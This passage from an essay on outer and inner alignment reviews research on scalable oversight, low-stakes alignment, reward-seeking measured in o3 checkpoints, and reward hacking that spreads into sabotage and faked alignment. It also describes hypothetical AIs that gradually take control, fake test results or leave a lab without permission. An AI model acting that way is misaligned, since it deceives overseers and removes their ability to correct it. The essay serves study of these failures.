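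He also suggests that an AI could judge a plan by combining how well it fits the idea of making many paperclips with how well it fits the idea that humans remain in control. The second idea concerns the whole course of events, since an AI that judged plans only by the final state could take control for a century and then give it back. A utility function over possible worlds can express this difference. But the AI might still find plans that fit its idea of human control without leaving people in control.

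Byrnes does not claim to have found a suitable reward, and he accepts that neuroscientists disagree about how much the brain relies on reinforcement learning. His argument matters most if advanced AI is built mainly with reinforcement learning. The commenter who described constitutions as rewards thought that much of the argument also applied to language models, because researchers mostly study how existing rewards work and rarely try new ones.

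### Overseeing systems smarter than their overseers

In his November 2025 post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger describes outer alignment more narrowly, as the problem of overseeing systems that are smarter than their overseers. The problem is hard because overseers lack ground truth, meaning a reliable way to find out whether a particular behaviour is good. If a person can read a record of what a model did and recognise a fault, developers can correct it and check again. They cannot do this if the work is too complex to understand or the fault is too subtle to notice.

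This description leaves out many of the failures in section 3. Anyone could see that the boat in CoastRunners was going in circles, and Hubinger expects developers to be able to train away faults they can easily detect. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls the alignment of models smarter than people "scalable oversight", a name Hubinger also uses for work on this problem.

Hubinger thought developers had "not really" encountered the problem yet. People sometimes needed a model's help to read long records, but only because of their length. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, similarly told Transformer in January 2026 that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that the basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better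 than he expected, but that much would break down once models were far beyond human ability. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Seth Herd of the Astera Institute said that good behaviour in limited roles is very little evidence about more capable and independent systems.

By late 2026, there was less reason to think that the problem was far off. In his introduction to *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview from that November, Dwarkesh Patel reports Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. This fits Hubinger's view that developers had not yet reached the hard part. But Christiano also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down, and he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control it.

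Some AI work, such as the formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups in section 3, was already hard for people to check by reading. A computer could still check each step of that proof, but there is no comparable ground truth for a business plan or an argument that an AI is safe.

According to Patel, Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence while AI is improving rapidly. People would then have to judge the solutions, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 100 of a kind they catch 10% of the time. The reviewers catch half of the 200 mistakes, and if training removes exactly those, 10 of the first kind and 90 of the second remain.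 The AI now makes half as many mistakes, but the reviewers catch only 18% of them.

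## Can finding a good objective be separated from the rest of alignment?

Most of the proposals in section 8 are ways to find a better objective, and they leave the problem of making a trained system behave well in new situations to other research. This division makes sense only if one problem can be solved without the other. Paul Christiano, whose work on amplification and honest reporting is also covered there, has described a setting in which that might be possible.

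### When no single decision matters much

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A cleaning robot meets this condition if the worst it can do before its engineers correct it is leave a few rooms dirty, but not if it can lock everybody out for good.

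Section 1's example of poor inner alignment, the robot that learned to bin white paper, is much less worrying when the stakes are low. Suppose all the contracts in the new office have copies. The robot throws some away, loses points under a good objective, and learns in the next round of training to leave contracts alone. The engineers did not have to foresee the contracts, because they train the robot on whatever it meets. The robot may make new mistakes in each new office, but they do little harm.

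To make this precise, suppose the system makes T decisions one after another. Let ρ be the most that any one of them can cost, assuming that the system behaves well from then on. Let k be the delay in learning, counted in decisions, so that the engineers can train on everything up to decision t before the system makes decision t + k. Christiano's goal is for the system's total utility to fall short of an aligned system's by no more than

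O(ρ · k · √T)

The O means "up to a constant factor", which we take to be 1 in this example. Suppose a bad decision costs at most $1 and the delay is 10 decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, the total loss is at most 1 × 10 × √10,000 = $1,000, or 10 cents per decision. Over a million decisions, it is at most $10,000, or 1 cent per decision. The limit grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss shrinks towards zero.

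The product ρk is roughly the damage a system can do before retraining corrects it. If one decision could burn down a $5 million building, the limit on damage after a million decisions would be $50 billion, so a system could burn down 10,000 buildings and still be within the limit.

### Why a perfect objective would then be enough

The simplest case is k = 1. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and is aligned at every later step. A perfect objective would give the engineers this number for any output. Let yₜ be the system's actual output at step t, and y*ₜ what an aligned system of similar ability would output.

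Because Uₜ(yₜ) already assumes good behaviour from the next step on, it equals the utility of doing the right thing at the next step:

Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(yₜ)

The system's total shortfall is therefore the sum of its separate mistakes:

shortfall = Σ (Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)), summed over all steps t

For example, suppose perfect behaviour throughout would be worth 100. A poor first decision lowers the best achievable total to 99, a good second decision leaves it there, and a bad third one lowers it to 97. The losses from the three decisions are 1, 0 and 2, which add up to the shortfall of 3.

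The perfect objective measures each of these mistakes, so the engineers can train the system to reduce them as it works. A standard result about learning from a stream of examples limits the total loss when the loss function is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped with a single bottom. Over T examples, gradient descent's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed parameters by an amount that grows no faster than √T.

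Neural network losses are not convex, so this last step is heuristic. Christiano replies that if gradient descent misses the best parameters, it makes both aligned and misaligned systems worse, so the fair comparison is with the best system that training can find. His reply requires showing that training can find an aligned system about as easily as an equally capable misaligned one, which he says any satisfactory approach must explain anyway. This is reasonable, but the assumption about training brings back part of what people usually call inner alignment.

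Nobody can calculate the true utilities. For example, it may take thirty years to find out whether an AI's pension advice was good. Christiano would settle for a system that, by our best expectations, does as well as an aligned one, even if it doesn't in every case.

The low-stakes assumption deliberately excludes irreversible acts, and this is its largest omission. A single one, such as seizing control of the training process, breaks the assumption because no retraining follows it. Christiano splits alignment roughly into the low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes. He thought he could define the first but did not quite know how to formulate the second.

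Finding a good objective can still be hard when the stakes of each decision are low. A company's safeguards might prevent any sudden change while an AI takes over 0.1% of people's remaining control each day. After 1,000 days, people would have about 37% of their original control left, though no single day mattered much. If people cannot understand the individual steps, they will not penalise them. Christiano therefore expects a good objective to require something like access to the information the model has, which the reporter in section 8 was meant to provide.

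One later reviewer of the proposal thought that existing techniques had largely solved both the low-stakes problem and outer alignment. The coding models in section 3 give reason to doubt this. Most coding tasks are low-stakes, because a developer can reject a bad change and retrain the model, yet models kept cheating where the tests allowed it. The reviewer's claim is more plausible for work that people can check easily.

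Christiano chose to work on low-stakes alignment because he finds "outer alignment" too vague to be a good research problem. If he had assumed that a model with a good objective would generalise correctly, he might have overlooked how it generalises from questions people can judge to questions they cannot. In a 2021 interview, he said that one cannot, in general, look at a system and point to its outer and inner parts.

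### Two stories about one disaster

Rohin Shah used a story to test whether researchers can at least sort failures into the two kinds. In it, an AI writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Human programmers merge the useful ones, and the AI gets a reward for each merge. During training, the programmers always judge correctly which pull requests are useful. After deployment, the AI builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements.

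In a longer version of the story, the AI noticed that it was in training and wrote useful pull requests to make people trust it, while already planning to take over.

Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers about both versions. Most called the short version an outer alignment failure, and almost all called the long version an inner alignment failure. But the long version only adds information to the short one, so anyone who is sure the long version describes an inner failure should call the short version inner too, or leave it undecided.

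A commenter replied that he had thought the short version was probably an outer failure, and that a new detail can change a verdict. This is consistent only if the long version is unlikely. For example, someone who is 90% sure that the short version is an outer failure, and certain that the long one is not, can give the long one at most a 10% chance. Shah guessed that most researchers would find the long version fairly likely. He also noted that people changed their minds quickly once they discussed the quiz, so the quiz may show only that first impressions are unreliable.

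He considered three ways to make the classification precise.

| Classify by | What somebody has to settle first | Verdict on the pull-request AI |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives: does the behaviour fit the objective used in training? | What the reward would have been in situations that never came up | Inner if the reward was for useful changes, outer if it was for getting a programmer to merge them |
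| Feedback: was any of the feedback in training bad? | What counts as good feedback | Inner if good feedback only has to reward good outputs. If the reasons must be good too, the long version is outer and the short one undecided |
| Root cause: did bad rewards or the learning method do more to cause the failure? | Which cause was the main one | Often none, because several causes combine |

Section 1 suggested a rough check of the first kind, scoring the unwanted behaviour against the objective as written. This works for the boat in CoastRunners and the agent that ran past the coin, because a program calculates the reward and anyone can see what it would give. The check is harder to apply when people supply the reward, because nobody has written down how they would rate a farm full of captive programmers.

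A commenter on Shah's post pointed out that we could often ask them. The commenter objected instead that a reward nobody gave during training cannot have influenced the system. It is odd to use that reward to decide what went wrong.

Classifying by feedback avoids this oddity and suggests a remedy. If the feedback was bad, developers can improve how they give it, and if it was good, they can train on more varied situations. The weakness is that the table's classifications depend on the definition of "good".

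Steven Byrnes defends the terms "inner" and "outer" alignment for training in which feedback depends only on behaviour. He asks whether the system was ever rewarded during training for doing something its programmers did not want. In Shah's two stories it never was, so both are inner failures. Byrnes adds that such training is almost certainly a terrible plan, and that the terms stop being meaningful once feedback also depends on what the system is thinking.

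Shah answered that Byrnes's rule is the feedback classification with one particular definition of "good", and that the classification could also cover thoughts if it required feedback to reward the right action for the right reasons. His remaining objection is that the definition doesn't specify how many bad rewards make a failure an outer one. If programmers wrongly merged 3 of 10,000 pull requests, for example, it is unclear whether bad feedback caused the disaster. Byrnes's rule settles the quiz only because Shah stipulated that the programmers never made a mistake, which can't be guaranteed in a real training run.

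The dilemma Byrnes described in section 8 also connects the two problems. An update that makes an AI more eager to hack into its own reward brings its goals closer to that reward. By definition, this improves inner alignment, but Byrnes does not want the update to happen.

Shah would use the distinction between outer and inner alignment only to organise a plan. Developers would decide what good feedback is, build a process that gives it, and then look for new situations in which the system acts badly and correct its behaviour there. If good feedback must account for the system's reasons for acting, then catching a deceptive model is part of giving feedback, although researchers have traditionally treated deception as an inner alignment problem.

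### Does the objective have to express what we want?

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner (2022) rejects the plan, which he describes as capturing what we want very precisely in a loss function, training on that loss, and getting the system to care about nothing else. He thinks every part is either needlessly difficult or unnecessary.

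Turner's main point is that the loss determines how each parameter changes, as in the formula for gradient descent in section 1. The system does not read the loss as an instruction, and it need not end up wanting the loss to be low. Turner compares the loss to a chisel and the trained system to a statue, and a sculptor doesn't need a chisel that looks like the statue. Similarly, to teach a dog to stand on its hind legs, a trainer may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. That reward is wrong as a description of what the trainer wants, but it is a useful step.

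Turner also thinks a system that did adopt the score as its goal would be dangerous. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could get him to care about working hard, or to care about making plans that she would rate as hard work. At first he would behave the same either way. But she has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve him. A son who cares about ratings starts to spend time near the gym. As he gets smarter he finds larger errors in her judgement, while a son who cares about working hard has no reason to look for them. Section 7 showed how a search for high scores picks out large errors, and in this case the trained system itself does the searching.

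Simpler goals do not seem to make a safe objective easier to find. Turner notes that nobody has found a score that a powerful agent could safely maximise, even for making diamonds or for copying one strawberry and then doing nothing. If the difficulty came from the complexity of human values, these goals should be much easier. He infers that it comes from having an agent maximise a score at all.

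An agent can also raise a machine-calculated score by altering the machine that calculates it. Penalties for tampering help only while they remain in place, and the tampering can remove them. Suppose honest work earns 1 point per step for 10,000 steps, or 10,000 points in total. An agent that tampers at the first step loses 1,000 points, but if it then gives itself 100 points at every later step, it ends with almost a million.

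Turner draws his evidence for an alternative from people. The human brain has circuits that produce reward, but most people do not live to activate them. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't trying to activate them. Turner contrasts him with a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her brain to relieve pain. She found that it also gave her erotic pleasure, and she spent whole days pressing its button while neglecting her family and hygiene. He concludes that human values are failures of inner alignment to the brain's rewards, and that researchers who insist on inner alignment rule out the only process known to have produced such values.

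He counts this as about one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds in favour of his view. That seems fair, because the human process is not very dependable. In a similar discussion, Byrnes observed that many adults try to take care of their children but many others do not, so raising an AI this way might work, but nobody would have a strong reason to expect it to.

### What an imperfect chisel does

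Wentworth's BigCo argument from section 2 already contains the best reply to Turner. A company that promotes people for writing long memos fills up with people who write long memos, even if none of them cares about promotion. Likewise, an error in the objective matters even if the system never adopts the objective as its goal, because if cheating earns a higher score, training strengthens whatever produced the cheating. The objective therefore has to reinforce the right behavior, even if it doesn't resemble the goals we want the system to have.

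This reply does not answer all of Turner's argument. The objective has to be right about the behaviour that training produces, but it may not have to be right about every plan a superintelligence could invent, a requirement he calls robust grading. Turner accepts that rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad is better, other things being equal. He thinks rewards matter most in early and middle training, when supervising a system is easier than it is later, though still difficult. A superintelligent system could secretly switch off its own learning to avoid being changed, and its rewards would then have no effect.

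Two of the researchers Turner criticises held milder positions than he had assumed. Christiano told him that a reward does not have to match what people want exactly, but in the situations a system can reach, it has to match closely enough that the system cannot predict where the two differ. Hubinger approved a dialogue in which Turner tried to state Hubinger's current view. In it, a trainer watches an AI through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever it reaches a gold coin at the end of a maze. A silver coin painted gold, or a fake video on the glass, would fool the trainer. That is acceptable if the trained AI simply wants gold coins. But Hubinger expects that in practice the trainer would need more rewards to rule out silver coins and discourage deception, so the flaws in the reward still need attention.

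Hubinger also thinks the biggest mistake in the original terminology was to assume that developers should first look for an aligned loss function and then train a model to optimise it.

A reviewer of Turner's post accepted the chisel comparison but drew the opposite lesson. The reviewer argued that if the loss does not determine a system's goals, developers have "even less control" over the result, which makes alignment harder. Turner writes that the central task is to learn how rewards turn into values inside a network, and deliberately offers no solution.

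The disagreement also affects how developers should guard against catastrophes. Daniel Ziegler described to Turner a plan, inspired by Christiano's, to guarantee that people can grade every training situation the AI can understand, and that the AI makes at least a tolerable decision in every situation it could meet after training. To get the second guarantee, developers might construct situations that tempt the AI to misbehave and penalise it when it does. Turner worries that this could damage a good system. Suppose an AI that cares about people comes to believe that someone outside the laboratory is dying and will be dead before it can get permission to leave, so it leaves without permission. Penalising it is meant to teach it to ask permission, but may make it care less about people who are dying.

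### Do models come to pursue the score?

Turner expected that trained agents would probably not make reward their main aim. Whether he is right affects how good an objective has to be, because a system that looks for errors in its objective will find more of them than one that only comes across them by chance.

Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, warns against judging this by how often models cheat. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), he distinguishes reward hacking, which is unwanted behaviour that earns a high reward, from reward-seeking, which is reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. A model can do either without the other.

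| | Does not think about the reward | Works out what would be rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Does what the designers want** | Solves a coding task | Considers faking the test results, expects a grader to notice, and solves the task |
| **Does something they do not want, for a high reward** | The boat that circles in the lagoon | Concludes that faking the results will pay, and fakes them |

Both models in the top row get the same score, so nobody can detect reward-seeking just by checking whether a model behaves well. The two reporters in section 8 present the same difficulty.

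Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI got around this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that values honesty. The other swaps what the grader and the leadership value. Both copies should follow the leadership if the model only cares about what the leadership wants, and the grader if it cares about the grader.

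They could have put the same information in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has promised its supervisor to be honest and can finish only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

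They also tried harmless preferences in 14 coding evaluations, such as whether to write quotation marks as single or double. To compare results across tasks, they measured the gap as a difference in log-odds, where the odds are the chance of an action divided by the chance of its opposite. The gap in the promise task rises from about 0.7 to 4.2. The average gap in favour of the grader across the coding evaluations also tended to rise during the run, though more clearly in some than in others. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, with no grader involved, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This suggests that the model was not just becoming more likely to follow any document it had read.

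The results count against a strong version of Turner's expectation. By late in the run, these models' beliefs about the grader had a large effect on their behavior, and this was explicit in some of their written reasoning. In one selected example, a user asked for an odd number, and the model gave an even one because it saw that a grader rewarded even numbers. Such a model has reason to look for errors in the objective, as Turner warned would be true of an agent aimed at a grader's output.

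The results do not show that reward had become the models' final goal. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might please graders to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to itself, and their method cannot distinguish this from valuing reward for its own sake. They also treat reward-seeking as varying by situation, so a model might seek reward on coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. The figures also do not describe the public version of o3, since the versions tested had no safety training.

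The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This does not overturn the o3 result, but it shows that this kind of training need not produce reward-seekers.

The classic reward-seeker wants a high reward on its current task, but other motives could produce much the same behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several neighbouring motives just as seriously, and that they carry different risks. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from Redwood, groups such motives together as a concern with performing well in training and evaluations. It describes current systems as increasingly like this, though still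 somewhat incoherent.

Developers can deliberately train a model to pursue a grader's approval. Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even when it knew that users would dislike the result. The model also exploited five supposed reward-model errors that the researchers had held back from this training. The experiment shows that such a goal can generalise, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

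### Why varied training might make it more likely

Developers usually respond to a failure like the white-paper robot's by training on more varied situations. If the training office also has banana skins and contracts on the floor, a rule about white paper no longer earns full points. This works only if the rule that still earns full points in all the varied situations is the one the developers intended.

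A reward-seeker survives it too. If the grader rewards throwing away the skins and keeping the contracts, a system that works out what the grader rewards will do both. Højmark and colleagues stress that training cannot penalise such a system as long as it predicts the grader correctly.

More varied training might even favor the habit of asking what the grader wants. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training attempts. If they are all on one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can be reinforced 10,000 times. If they are divided evenly among 100 kinds of task, each such trick can be reinforced only 100 times, while the habit can still be reinforced 10,000 times. The habit could then overtake the tricks even if it starts out much rarer than any of them.

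*Physics of RL* studies this idea in a simplified mathematical model. In this model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate in the end, however unlikely it is at the start. When initial probability and variety are plotted on logarithmic axes, the boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. Each tenfold drop in the initial probability can therefore be offset by multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

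Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, develops a more general way to measure such pressures. It breaks down the increase in a trait during reinforcement learning into the pressures that cause it, and tests this framework on several training set-ups. Such measurements could help to check whether variety favours reward-seeking, which so far is a hypothesis based on a toy model. Even if it does, reward-seeking need not become dominant in any particular model, since the intended behaviour may also work in every environment. The outcome then depends on which of the two is more common at the start and easier to strengthen.

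If the hypothesis holds, inner and outer alignment are much harder to treat separately. More varied training is the standard remedy for a system that has learned the wrong rule from a good objective. If it produces a system that follows the grader instead, the system's behaviour will be only as good as the grader, so solving the inner problem makes it more urgent to get the objective right.

This work also brings Turner's and Wentworth's views closer together. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) treats a cognitive pattern as a computation inside an AI that influences its actions. One example, borrowed from Turner, is a pattern that makes the AI reach for rubbish whenever it recognises some in the middle of its view. Patterns gain or lose influence through selection. On this account, the loss acts as a chisel, as Turner says, by selecting among patterns, as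 Wentworth says. Turner and Wentworth disagree mainly about how much a designer can predict from the selection rule alone.

### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that an error in the objective can also change behaviour that the objective doesn't reward. Their model learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. It then began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including attempting sabotage and pretending to be aligned. The researchers had first given the model information about ways to cheat, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen without that information.

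This failure is very hard to classify as outer or inner. The tests gave a high score to cheating, which is bad feedback by any of Shah's definitions. But no test gave a high score to sabotage, so judged by the sabotage alone, the feedback was fine and the model generalised badly. A developer who studied only how well models generalise would miss the flaw in the tests that led to the sabotage.

Højmark and colleagues interpret this and similar results as cases in which a model comes to treat the grader's approval as a separate target from doing the task. Their own study compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat. The grader's supposed preferences shifted the behaviour of the version trained to cheat by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. Learning to cheat on some tasks seems to have made the model more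 of a reward-seeker on others.

Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy that leaves the scores unchanged. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheats and gets rewarded for it, but doing so no longer goes against its instructions, and the cheating spreads less to other behaviour. Højmark and colleagues note that unwanted effects can remain.

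This is good evidence for Turner's claim that a reward is not simply a statement of a goal. The same reward for the same act taught the model different things, depending on what the developers had told it. Careful objectives still matter, because the model would have had no cheating to generalise from if the test had been impossible to cheat on.

Good behaviour can spread in the same way. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment from the same year that rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic scenarios. The model also improved on several other tests of alignment. OpenAI did not publish the details of its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien tried to reproduce the result with open models and their own data. They trained a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, for 100 steps, with 51,200 attempts at prompts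 in total. It improved in areas outside its training and became better at resisting prompts that asked it to play a harmful character.

The same method had much weaker effects on two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that the newer models had less room for improvement and the invented training scenarios were not good enough to teach them much. If that is right, developers cannot judge an objective without knowing which model they will train on it.
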